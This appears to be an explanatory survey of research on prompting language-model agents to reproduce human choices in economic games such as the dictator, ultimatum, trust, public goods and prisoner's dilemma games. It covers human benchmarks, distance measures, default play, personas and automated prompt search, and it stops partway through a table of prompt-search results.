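# Prompting language-model agents to play economic games as people do

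## The games, how people play them, and how a match is measured

In economic games, people divide, pool or risk money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists have used them for decades to measure how much of their own money people will give up to help or punish a stranger, or risk by trusting one. A large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue the text it is given, can also play these games. A researcher types in the rules, asks for a choice and records the answer. An agent is a language model that has been given instructions and a player's choices to make. With neutral instructions, models tend to make a much narrower range of choices than people do, so researchers write, search for and tune the instructions (the prompt) until the agent's choices resemble those of human players.

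Researchers prompt agents to play economic games as people do for two reasons. The first is to make behavioural experiments cheaper. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, a review of simulations that replace people with language models, list lower cost, tighter control, easier repetition and fewer ethical difficulties among the advantages. These advantages depend on the agents playing as people would. The second reason is to understand and guide the agents themselves. Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, argue that as AI plays a larger role in the world, people need to predict how it will behave and direct it to behave well. For that purpose, it is less important that an agent resembles humans than that it follows instructions reliably, so that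 an agent told to be fair in one situation is also fair in the next.

### Five games

The stakes in the first four games below follow Xie and colleagues, who compared agents with players on MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments.

In the **dictator game** one player, the dictator, has $100 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing.

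The **ultimatum game** adds a veto to the dictator game. A proposer offers the responder some part of $100, and the responder either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. If both players care only about their own money, the responder takes any positive offer, and the proposer, expecting this, offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Real proposers may offer more because they are generous or because they fear a refusal. Dictators can't be refused, so comparing the two games gives a rough idea of which motive explains the higher offers.

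In the **trust game**, also called the investment game, an investor has $100 and chooses how much of it to pass to a banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker then decides how much to send back. If the investor passes everything, the pair has $300 to share. But a self-interested banker returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who foresees this passes nothing.

In the **public goods game**, four players start with $20 each. Every dollar a player puts into the common pool pays 50 cents to each of the four, including the contributor, so it earns the group $2 but costs the contributor a net 50 cents. Each player ends with $40 if all four contribute everything, and with $20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. A player always earns more by contributing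 less, whatever the others do, so self-interested players would contribute nothing.

The **prisoner's dilemma** reduces the same conflict to two players and two actions, which they choose at the same time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, uses these standard payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
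|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

Defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is thus the dominant strategy, the better choice for a money-maximiser whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 3 each. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state the general conditions in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. The conditions involve four payoffs: the temptation payoff T (5 in the table), the reward for mutual cooperation R (3), the punishment for mutual defection P (1) and the sucker's payoff S (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. They also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest combined earnings (6 against 5 in the table).

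Experimenters run the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game either once or over many rounds. Repetition makes it harder to predict what a self-interested player will do, because such a player may cooperate early in the hope that the other player will keep cooperating.

### What people do

People depart from the self-interested prediction in all five games, by amounts that experimenters have measured many times. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred published dictator experiments. Dictators give about 28% of the endowment on average, the figure that Bin Tareaf takes as the human benchmark. About 36% give nothing, which implies that the other 64% give about 44% on average.

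Small changes to the rules can shift these figures. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a register of replications. They found that dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player, whereas Engel had found no significant effect. A researcher who wants to compare an agent with "the human figure" should therefore check that the agent has the same choices as the humans had.

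For the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf's benchmarks from earlier meta-analyses are an average offer of 40% of the money and a rejection rate of 16%. In the trust game, investors send half of what they have on average, and bankers return 37% of what is available to them. At that rate, $50 sent by an investor triples to $150, and the banker returns about $55, which leaves the investor with a gain of about $5.

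The rate at which people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is less firmly established. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analytic average of 37%. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis found an average of 47% across 37 studies, with individual studies ranging from 5% to 97%. Bin Tareaf uses a range of 20% to 50%, based on a later meta-analysis.

Some of this spread comes from the payoffs. Mengel's later meta-analysis, *Risk and Temptation* (2018), used 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to examine which features of the payoff table go with more cooperation. Her index of risk, (P − S)/P, is the proportional loss from cooperating with a defector. Her index of temptation, (T − R)/T, is the proportional gain from defecting on a cooperator. She found that risk explained cooperation best in one-shot games, and temptation explained it best in games with a fixed number of rounds. Gächter and colleagues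 disagree about the one-shot games. When they removed the games in Mengel's sample that do not meet the two conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, neither index had a significant effect. In their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, the most robust influence was efficiency, (R − P)/R, the proportional gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Efficiency is two thirds in the table above. Whoever is right, it is much better to compare an agent's cooperation rate with human play under the same payoffs than with a general average.

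Public goods games produce the most regular results. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, assembled 237 of them, with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49% of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At a constant rate, they would reach 27% in the tenth round. Bin Tareaf's benchmark for that round is 15%, with a tolerance of ten points either way, so an agent that followed the average decline would fail the test. The discrepancy is not necessarily a mistake, since the speed of decline depends on group size and on the return to contributing, but it shows that whether an agent passes can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

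Why contributions fall is a matter of dispute, and the dispute bears on what it would mean for an agent to play "as people do". On one account most players are conditional cooperators: they contribute when others do and stop when others stop. They begin hopefully, meet some free riders, and cut back. Burton-Chellew and West defend the rival account, on which many players do not understand the game at first and slowly learn that contributing costs them money. To test it, they calculated how much of the possible variation in a player's payoff is in that player's own hands. With N players and a return of r to each player per dollar contributed (r being less than 1), the share is

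(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)].

In the game with four players and a return of 50 cents, this share is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or one quarter. The larger the share, the more easily a player can notice that contributing loses money, and contributions did fall faster in games where the share was larger.

They also ran an experiment in which people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people's choices affected their payoffs, so concern for others could not influence what they put in. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, inputs still fell from 46% to 15% over sixteen rounds, while in the two treatments where players had little influence over their own payoffs, inputs finished at just over half. Perhaps the hardest result for the altruistic account to explain is that people started at only about 66% in games with a return above 1, where contributing everything is best for both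 the individual and the group. However, recent studies of conditional cooperation that control for players' beliefs about one another classify only 4–10% of participants as confused. The falling curve has since become a test for language models as well, but if two such different accounts can both explain it in people, an agent that reproduces it matches people's choices but not necessarily their motives.

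These averages hide large differences between people. An agent that gave exactly $28 in every dictator game would match the human mean, but it would be off by $28 for the 36% of people who give nothing. In public goods games, around 70% of players contribute nothing in the final round, so the low average in that round comes mostly from many zeros and a few substantial contributions. The target for an agent is therefore the distribution of choices, meaning the share of people who make each one.

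The human distribution always comes from a particular population. When Xie and colleagues fitted prompts to separate groups in dictator data from Engel's study, the prompts for students leaned more towards selfishness than those for non-students. The MobLab players are mostly college students, and the $100 they divided in the dictator game was fictitious.

### From a prompt to a distribution

Chat models accept instructions in two places. The system prompt, usually written by a developer, sets how the model should behave throughout a conversation. The user prompt is the message to which the model replies. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, the system prompt describes a character or a set of motives, and the user prompt contains the rules of the game. The baseline is the default prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." Lu and colleagues reproduce a typical user prompt for the dictator game. In it,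 the allocator is randomly matched with an unknown person and has €10, while the recipient has nothing. The model must reply with the amount to transfer and give no reasoning.

A model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions because of the way it produces text. It builds its reply one token (a word, a number or a fragment of either) at a time. For each possible next token i it computes a score s(i), and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is:

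p(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ), where the sum runs over all possible tokens j.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would answer "50" with probability 80% and "30" with probability 20%. At 0.7, the baseline setting in Bin Tareaf's experiments, the probability of "50" rises to 88%. At 0.3, which Bin Tareaf also tried, it is 99%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, and above 1 the two probabilities move closer together.

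To get a distribution, the researcher sends the same prompt many times, each in a fresh session, and counts the answers. In a shared session, the model's earlier answers would be part of its input and would influence later ones. Xie and colleagues ran 10 sessions for each of their tuned prompts and 100 for the default. Ten sessions give only a rough estimate of how often the model cooperates. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 sessions.

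The distribution of human choices is spread out because it contains different people, some of whom would give nothing every time. The spread from repeated calls to one prompt comes from random draws over tokens, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have the same shape. Raising the temperature adds randomness, but it does not add distinct selfish and generous players. Many researchers therefore use a mixture, which is a set of different prompts with weights. For example, they might draw a selfish prompt 36% of the time and a fair-minded one 64% of the time, then pool the answers.

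### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Two measures recur in this research. The **Wasserstein distance** is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. One can picture each distribution as a heap of sand along a line of possible choices, and the distance as the least work that reshapes one heap into the other. For choices in whole dollars there is a simple formula. Let F(x) be the share of people who give x dollars or less, and G(x) the same share for the agent. Then

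W = Σ |F(x) − G(x)|, summed over every whole-dollar amount x.

If half of the people give $0 and half give $50, while the agent always gives $25, the two averages are identical. But W = 25, because all of the probability has to move by $25.

The distance is in the units of the choice, here dollars, which makes it easy to read within one game but hard to compare across games. Bin Tareaf therefore divides it by the width of the range of choices, so that 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes 0.25. Xie and colleagues report public goods distances above 20, which is impossible if players choose amounts from $0 to $20, so those figures are presumably rescaled, perhaps to percentages of the endowment. For the dictator game, they report a distance of 0.69 between a random sample of 1,000 human plays and the full human data, so an agent with a distance near 0.69 is a good match.

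**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one distribution predicts data that come from another. If P(x) is the share of people who choose x and Q(x) is the share of the agent's answers that are x, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

People cooperate 40% of the time and the agent cooperates 80% of the time, so the KL divergence is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38.

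The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Swapping people and agent changes the result, to 0.33 in the same example. If the agent never makes a choice that some people make, Q(x) is zero for that choice and the divergence is infinite. This happens easily with a few dozen calls per prompt, so in practice one has to group neighbouring choices together or add a small probability to every option.

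The Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence can disagree sharply. If every person gives $50 and the agent always gives $49, the Wasserstein distance is only 1, but the KL divergence is infinite because it ignores how close the amounts are. The Wasserstein distance is therefore usually more sensible for divisions of money, while either measure works for a choice between cooperating and defecting, which has no intermediate options.

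Some researchers test whether agents match people as well as measuring the distance between them, and the result can depend on whether they assume a match or a difference until the data show otherwise. Xie and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between F and G, and they count an agent's play as indistinguishable from human play if the test detects no difference. They also run a relaxed version that first groups nearby amounts together. Both versions are easier to pass with less data, because small samples hide differences. Bin Tareaf instead uses equivalence tests, which are harder to pass with less data. These set a margin in advance, five percentage points for dictator giving, and an agent passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human average lies inside that margin. However, they compare only averages, so an agent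 that always gave $28 would pass.

### Three things one might try to match

The word "match" covers three targets in this literature, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

Researchers most often try to match the distribution of a population's choices in a single game. A close match is almost guaranteed if they can find a prompt that produces each possible choice, because they can then weight the prompts by how often people make each choice. Such a match shows that prompts can produce the full range of human behaviour, but it is little evidence that the prompts capture anything about the people, since the researchers used the human data to choose the weights.

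Matching one person's choices across several games is harder. Two populations could each have half their people give $50 as dictators and half give nothing, and half cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If only the givers cooperate in the first population and only the non-givers cooperate in the second, the results of each game are still identical, so a mixture fitted to one game at a time could not distinguish the populations. Matching choices across games therefore requires data on the same individuals in several games, which large datasets often lack. The MobLab data that Xie and colleagues use contain 82,057 plays by 68,779 people, or about 1.2 plays per person.

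The remaining target is play in a held-out game, one whose human data had no part in choosing the prompts. The researcher fixes the prompts (and any weights) on some games, changes only the rules in the user prompt, and compares the agent's choices with what people did in the new game. This test matters most to anyone who hopes to replace a human experiment, because such experiments are run to find an answer nobody knows yet. The test is weaker when the new game is famous, because published accounts of the game can still be in the model's training text even if its data was kept out of the tuning. The model may then repeat a well-known result without working anything out from the rules. Bin Tareaf addresses this by altering the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer earns the most. In one version of the ultimatum game, for example, a responder who refuses an offer receives 40 points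 instead of nothing, so a responder who wants money should now refuse the offers of 20 or 30 that used to be worth accepting.

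## Default play and hand-written personas

To judge what a prompt adds, we need to know how the model plays without it. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) was an early and influential comparison of default play with human play. The models it tested are now old, but later researchers have reused its games, its human data and much of its analysis.

### A Turing test for choices

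Mei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave the models the instructions that players on the MobLab platform had received, and ran each role thirty times in separate sessions. The games were the five described above and a sixth that measures attitudes to risk. In the sixth, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if an opened box contains a bomb. The human data came from 88,595 players.

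In each round of the test, the researchers draw one choice at random from the model's answers and one from the human data, and count whichever is more common among people as the more human. After 10,000 draws, they compare the model's wins and losses with those of a randomly chosen person, who wins and loses equally often against other people. GPT-4 did better than a random person on average and in five of the eight roles. GPT-3.5 did better in only two roles, and worse on average. GPT-4 clearly failed in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated too often, and as the investor in the trust game, where it usually invested half the money while people tend towards the extremes.

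This tests whether a single choice is typical, not whether a set of choices looks like a population's. In Engel's pooled dictator data, 36% of people give nothing, which is the most common choice. An agent that always gave nothing would tie with those people and beat the other 64%, so it would never lose, while a perfect copy of the human population would win only as often as it lost. Mei and colleagues note that a judge who also knew how the model usually plays could reach the opposite verdict, because an agent that always makes the same choice would be easy to recognize.

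The models' choices were distributed differently from people's in ways the test does not detect. GPT-4 split the money equally every time, both as a dictator and as a proposer in the ultimatum game. It cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma in 91.7% of sessions, and GPT-3.5 did so in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. Neither model ever gave nothing as a dictator, returned nothing as a banker or contributed nothing to the public good, although a substantial share of people do each of these things. The most common minimum offer GPT-4 would accept as a responder was $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would take, and the next most common was $50.

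Mei and colleagues argue that a narrow distribution is not surprising, because thirty runs of one model are more like thirty answers from one person than one answer each from thirty people. That is a fair point when testing whether the model could pass for a person, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants thirty runs to stand in for thirty participants.

They also estimated what the models' choices would be maximising if they were maximising anything. The candidate was a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

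U = b · (own payoff) + (1 − b) · (partner's payoff),

where b = 1 is pure selfishness, b = 0 is pure selflessness and b = 0.5 amounts to maximising the total. For each value of b, they calculated the highest U a player could expect against a random human partner, and then the proportion by which the actual choices fell short of it. The best estimate of b is the one with the smallest average squared shortfall. It was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people.

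The estimate of 0.5 is less informative than it looks, partly because it fits any choice in some games. In the dictator game, the two payoffs always add up to $100, so at b = 0.5, U is $50 whatever the dictator gives. The banker's choice in the trust game also makes no difference to U at b = 0.5. Mei and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the square roots of the payoffs, which makes an equal split the best choice at b = 0.5. The estimate for people then moved further towards selfishness. The best fit also differs between games, and for the models' play in the ultimatum game alone it was b = 1.

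*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extended the comparison to five model families. They collected fifty answers per role from each model, ran the Turing test, and also measured the Wasserstein distance between whole distributions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate in the Turing test, 46.4%, but its distance from the human distribution was 22.3, within the five leading models' range of 20 to 24. Except for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differed from both the humans and the other models, those models were only 4 to 13 apart from one another. Three of the five cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma every time.

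An old version of GPT-3.5 played most like people, probably because its choices varied more. The smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models also gave more varied answers than the larger ones in their families. So at least among models up to mid-2024, greater capability didn't bring default play closer to the human distribution, and may have moved it further away. The models also weren't consistent in their generosity. Gemini often split the money equally as a dictator, but as a proposer it offered $90 to $99 in many runs, which is hard to explain by either fairness or fear of refusal.

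### How neutral is a neutral prompt?

All of these results depend on the exact prompt, and there are many ways to write a neutral one. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested how much the choice of prompt matters in the dictator game. They wrote ten equivalent versions of the instructions by hand and ran each ten times on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They then varied the system prompt, the amount of money and the unit, one at a time, with eight variants of each. Some units were litres of water or kilograms of rice instead of money.

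Most models tended to split the endowment equally in every condition, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When the models didn't split it equally, they usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the endowment, and only Qwen tended noticeably towards keeping it. DeepSeek and Claude gave close to half in every condition.

Short system prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference to most models, but some longer ones did. Einwiller and colleagues tested four system prompts that companies use in their own products. The one for DeepSeek made several other companies' models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while the one for Claude had no comparable effect. None of the four prompts is about dividing money, but such prompts can still affect play, so an agent in a commercial product may play differently from the same model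 in an experiment with a one-line prompt.

Some of the sensitivity is plainly arbitrary. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people give a smaller share of larger amounts. A researcher who used only one wording could easily mistake an effect of this kind for a stable tendency. (Each model also converted its own free-form answers into numbers, so errors at that stage may account for a little of the variation.)

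### A closer match without personas

In one study, models did come close to human play with a default system prompt. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. The visitors had played one-shot games against random opponents for lottery tickets.

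Each game used the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was always 10 points, and the punishment for mutual defection, P, was 5. The sucker's payoff, S, ranged over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the temptation, T, over those from 5 to 15, giving 121 combinations. Only the games with T above 10 and S below 5 are prisoner's dilemmas. If T is below 10 and S is above 5, cooperation earns more whatever the other player does, and economists call this a harmony game. In most of the remaining games, the best choice depends on what the other player does.

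The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", with no persona, but the researchers worked hard on everything else. When they used the original human instructions, the models often treated the game as a contest and defected to beat the other player, even in harmony games where this cost them points. The researchers cut the background information, replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with A and B, and added that a player's prize depended only on that player's own points. They then tried four ways of getting an answer:

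1. Ask for a one-letter choice.
2. Ask for a longer answer, and have a second model extract the choice.
3. Also tell the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs within each group.
4. Also have the second model check the reasoning for false comparisons, misread rules and conclusions that don't follow, and run the game again if it finds any.

When Llama 3.1 8B gave one-letter answers, its cooperation looked almost random across the 121 games. A recognisable pattern emerged as the researchers added the other steps, and the full procedure produced the results below. Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for self-interested players, is a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

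| | Average cooperation | Mean squared gap from people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.065 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.096 | 0.78 |

Llama's result is good, and clearly better than the equilibrium prediction. Its typical gap from human play is about 18 percentage points per game (the square root of 0.031), compared with 31 for the equilibrium. Some of Llama's gap is noise, because twenty runs per game leave a standard error of up to 11 points. Under the same procedure, Qwen played much more like the equilibrium (a correlation of 0.93) than like people.

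Llama's match with people may have come partly from the tuning. Cera Palatsi and colleagues picked the prompt versions that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, rather than fitting the prompts directly to the human data. They chose these games because cooperation is the only sensible choice in them, so failing to cooperate suggests a misunderstanding. But people also cooperate distinctly more in these games, so this criterion pushed the models towards one of the main features of the human pattern. The checking prompt may also have influenced the results. In all three of its examples of good reasoning, the player picks the option with both the higher best payoff and the higher worst payoff, which is a particular way to think about a game. However, all three models went through the same procedure and only one ended up close to people, so the procedure can't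 be the whole explanation.

The result is also compatible with agents that differ a lot from individual players. The original experimenters had sorted the visitors into types: 20% "optimists", who cooperate if R is greater than T; 21% "pessimists", who cooperate if S is greater than P; 30% "envious" players, who cooperate if S is at least T; 17% "trustful" players, who always cooperate; and 12% with no clear rule. Suppose the last group cooperates half the time. In a typical game with S at least T, the four types with a rule all cooperate, so the predicted rate is 94%. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the trustful type does, so the predicted rate is 23%. The human average in each game therefore combines people who follow different rules. Twenty independent runs of Llama can reproduce that average even if nothing in them corresponds to the types.

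This helps to explain why Cera Palatsi and colleagues could do without personas. When there are only two options, the cooperation rate fully describes the distribution of choices, and random sampling of tokens can in principle produce any rate. In the dictator game, sampling would have to produce a large group who give nothing, a smaller group who give half and some who give amounts in between, and the default results above suggest that it doesn't. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have also published predictions for 320 further combinations of payoffs that nobody had yet tested on people.

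### Personas that describe a motive

A persona is a hand-written description of a character for the model to play. Even a single word can have a large effect. When Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play the responder in the ultimatum game as a mathematician, it accepted as little as $1 in most sessions, which maximises money. When asked to play as a legislator, it usually demanded $50.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, studied such effects more systematically. They built on an experiment by the economist John Horton, who had told GPT-3 models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The more advanced models followed these instructions, but the instructions made no difference to the older ones. Horton's instructions come close to stating the answer, so Phelps and Russell wrote roles that don't refer to the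 payoffs, to test whether a model could turn an ordinary description of a person into choices. They tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, so the results show what was possible then.

The researchers tested five roles with three wordings each. The cooperative role included a diplomatic negotiator, the competitive role a "ruthless equities trader", the altruistic role a "selfless philanthropist" and the selfish role a "cunning strategist". The control wordings were "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and a blank. For each of the fifteen wordings, they drew thirty random combinations of details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each of the resulting 450 simulated participants played repeatedly at two temperatures on all three versions of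 the model.

In the dictator game a participant chose one of five possible gifts. The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0 in dollars. There were four kinds of partner: one who always defected, one who always cooperated, and two who played tit for tat, which means copying the participant's previous move. One of the tit-for-tat partners opened by cooperating and the other by defecting. The averages over all versions and partners were:

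| Role | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The roles rank in the order their descriptions suggest, but nothing in the design determines how far apart they are. Phelps and Russell compared the roles with one another and not with people, so the altruistic role's gift of 44% shows little more than that it is more generous than the selfish role. The difference between the altruistic and cooperative roles in the dictator game was not statistically significant.

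In the control condition, which used neutral descriptions, GPT-3.5 gave 18%, less than people do, whereas Mei and colleagues had found it more generous than the median person. A likely reason is that Phelps and Russell told participants in every role that the object was to earn money for themselves. That sentence in the user prompt may have moved the baseline by as much as some of the personas did.

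The roles were harder to play well in the repeated game, where a sensible player has to react to the partner. Against the tit-for-tat partner who opens by cooperating, defecting in every round earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22, while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns 5 × 5 + 7 = $32. Against a partner who always cooperates, constant defection earns the most, $42. A selfish player who understands the game should cooperate with the first partner until the last round and always defect against the second.

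The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 showed some sign of this. Its selfish participants' odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with that tit-for-tat partner as with the unconditional cooperator. In the newest version, from November 2023, the partner made no significant difference to how selfish participants played. Phelps and Russell had predicted a fixed low level of cooperation for the selfish role, so they count the newer version as closer to their hypothesis. It is not obviously better play, though, because a selfish agent that ignores its partner's behavior earns less than it could by adapting to it.

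The cooperative role had a different weakness. As predicted, its participants cooperated much more with cooperative partners than with defecting ones. However, they did not distinguish significantly, in any of the three versions, between the partner who always defected and the tit-for-tat partner whose first move was to defect. The difference matters because the tit-for-tat partner returns cooperation a round later, while the constant defector never does. A participant who also played tit for tat would cooperate in one round out of six against the constant defector and in three out of six against the tit-for-tat partner. Participants may have failed to distinguish the two partly because a participant who also opens with defection sees the same behaviour from both until it tries cooperating.

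Phelps and Russell expected the altruistic role to cooperate regardless of what its partner did. In the newest version it nearly did, cooperating at least 75% of the time against every partner, but in the older versions it cooperated less when the partner defected. The researchers regard three of the study's ten hypotheses as clearly supported: the cooperative role cooperated more than the selfish and competitive ones, cooperation was higher in the repeated game than in the dictator game, and the cooperative role responded to whether its partner opened cooperatively.

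### Personas that describe a person

The roles in Phelps and Russell's experiment state a motive more or less openly. Someone simulating a population would rather start from facts about its members, such as age, income and education, and have the model infer how such people behave. Ji Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024) tried this in the dictator game with ten models, from small open ones to GPT-4o.

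For each trial, Ma's program assembled a random persona from nine demographic variables and one of the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types. It also varied the amount at stake, from $10 to $100, and whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. In half of the instructions, the dictator could take money from the recipient as well as give it. Each model played 10,000 trials as the person described. In a parallel set of trials, the model had to predict what such a person would do.

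Many of the models struggled with the arithmetic. Ma counted a trial as valid only if the final amounts followed from the transfer, and the share of valid trials ranged from 96% for Llama 3.1 70B to 5% for Qwen2.5 7B. In valid trials, most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. By Engel's figures, 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything, which leaves about 42% who give some other amount. Only Llama 3.1 70B produced something close to a continuous spread, and it still differed from the human one.

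The comparison is imperfect because the rules differ. In Ma's version both players start with the same sum and only the dictator receives extra money, so giving half of the extra leaves the two equal. In the standard game the recipient usually starts with nothing. People also give less when they are allowed to take, so data from people playing by Ma's rules would have been a better benchmark. But these differences alone are unlikely to turn a broad human distribution into two spikes.

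Ma then tested whether persona details changed giving in the same direction as they do in people. For each model, Ma used a regression to estimate the effect of every trait and condition on the share transferred, then compared the sign of each effect with the consensus of human studies. Of the twelve factors with such a consensus, Llama 3.1 405B matched it on ten and GPT-4o on only two, both features of the situation. No model gave the expected result for age.

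In total, the models in Ma's study agreed with human studies in 26 of 40 cases for the four features of the situation, but in only 32 of 80 for the eight personal traits. They responded fairly reliably to the prospect of meeting the recipient and to the option of taking, but much less reliably to the dictator's assigned traits. Asking the models for a prediction about the person, instead of asking them to be the person, produced similarly inconsistent results.

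Ma concludes that a human identity alone does not produce human-like behaviour, and suggests that companies' efforts to remove stereotypes from their models may be part of the reason. This is plausible, since a model that gives the same amount whether it is assigned a male or a female identity may be doing what its developers intended. The benchmark is also limited because matching the sign of an effect does not show that its size is right, and with thousands of trials even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. A model could match all twelve signs and still have the wrong average and spread.

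Combining roles can easily produce the right average. If a researcher drew Phelps and Russell's altruistic role 59% of the time and their selfish role 41% of the time, the average gift would be 0.59 × 44% + 0.41 × 5% = 28%, which matches Engel's figure for people. However, most of the gifts would be either nothing or half. Matching the rest of the distribution requires prompts that lead to gifts of 10% or 30%, and words like "selfless" and "cunning" are little help in writing them.

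## Searching for prompts that reproduce observed choices

Xie and colleagues automated prompt writing. They start from a choice that people made and have a language model write and revise a system prompt until the agent makes the same choice. The resulting prompt, which they call a behavioural code, is a short description of motives that leads the model to a given action. A second procedure combines many codes into a mixture that reproduces the whole distribution of human choices. More boldly, they propose treating the codes as clues to why people chose as they did.

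The human data are first-round choices by 68,779 MobLab players from 58 countries. They cover seven roles: the dictator, the proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, the investor and banker in the trust game, a contributor to the public good, and a player opening boxes in the bomb game. They do not include the prisoner's dilemma. The banker always has $150 to divide, after an investment of $50. Because every choice comes from a first round, the data do not cover how people respond to one another in later rounds.

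### How the search works

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both writes the codes and plays the games. For each target action, the search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the rules of the game and the target action. It writes a system prompt, beginning "You are", that should lead a chatbot to choose that action.
2. The researchers use this code as the system prompt and collect ten answers in separate sessions.
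3. They compare the most common answer with the target. If the two are equal, the run ends.
4. Otherwise they tell GPT-4o what the most common answer was, ask for a better prompt and test it in the same way. They allow up to three revisions.
5. They carry out five such runs for each target, each with a fresh first draft.

The instructions forbid the writer from repeating the rules, mentioning anything specific to the game, or directly implying the desired choice. Without this restriction, the search would be trivial, because a prompt such as "You always give $30" would reproduce the choice without explaining it.

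In one example, the researchers searched for a code that would make GPT-4o give nothing as the dictator. The first code described a strategic decision-maker "who always seeks to maximize your own benefit", and GPT-4o mostly gave $1. Given this result, the writer produced a code for an "uncompromising negotiator who prioritizes keeping all resources to yourself", and GPT-4o gave $0.

The first code already described the right motive, since a person who cares only about money gives nothing, but GPT-4o still gave a dollar. The revision fixed this with wording that nearly states the action, because a player who must keep all resources has little left to decide.

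Other codes also mix reasons with amounts. *AI Behavioral Science*, a slide presentation by Mei, Xie and colleagues, shows three more codes for the dictator game. The code for giving $30 describes a "decisive and assertive individual" who values personal gain. The code for $50 describes someone who "always leans towards fairness and balance". The code for $70 describes a generous person who often gives "significantly more than what others might expect", a phrase that describes the gift as much as it explains it.

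### How often the search succeeds

Xie and colleagues keep every draft, including the failures. A code that aims at $37 and produces $40 is still a usable code for $40. The seven roles yielded 10,696 codes in total, and the counts give a rough idea of how often the search hit its targets exactly. Five runs produce at least five codes, if every first draft succeeds, and at most twenty, if every run goes through all three revisions. If the researchers searched for every whole-dollar choice (or every number of boxes), the averages are:

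| Role | Codes | Possible choices | Codes per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1,892 | 101 | 18.7 |
| Proposer | 1,970 | 101 | 19.5 |
| Responder | 1,765 | 101 | 17.5 |
| Investor | 1,517 | 101 | 15.0 |
| Banker | 2,607 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Public goods | 360 | 21 | 17.1 |
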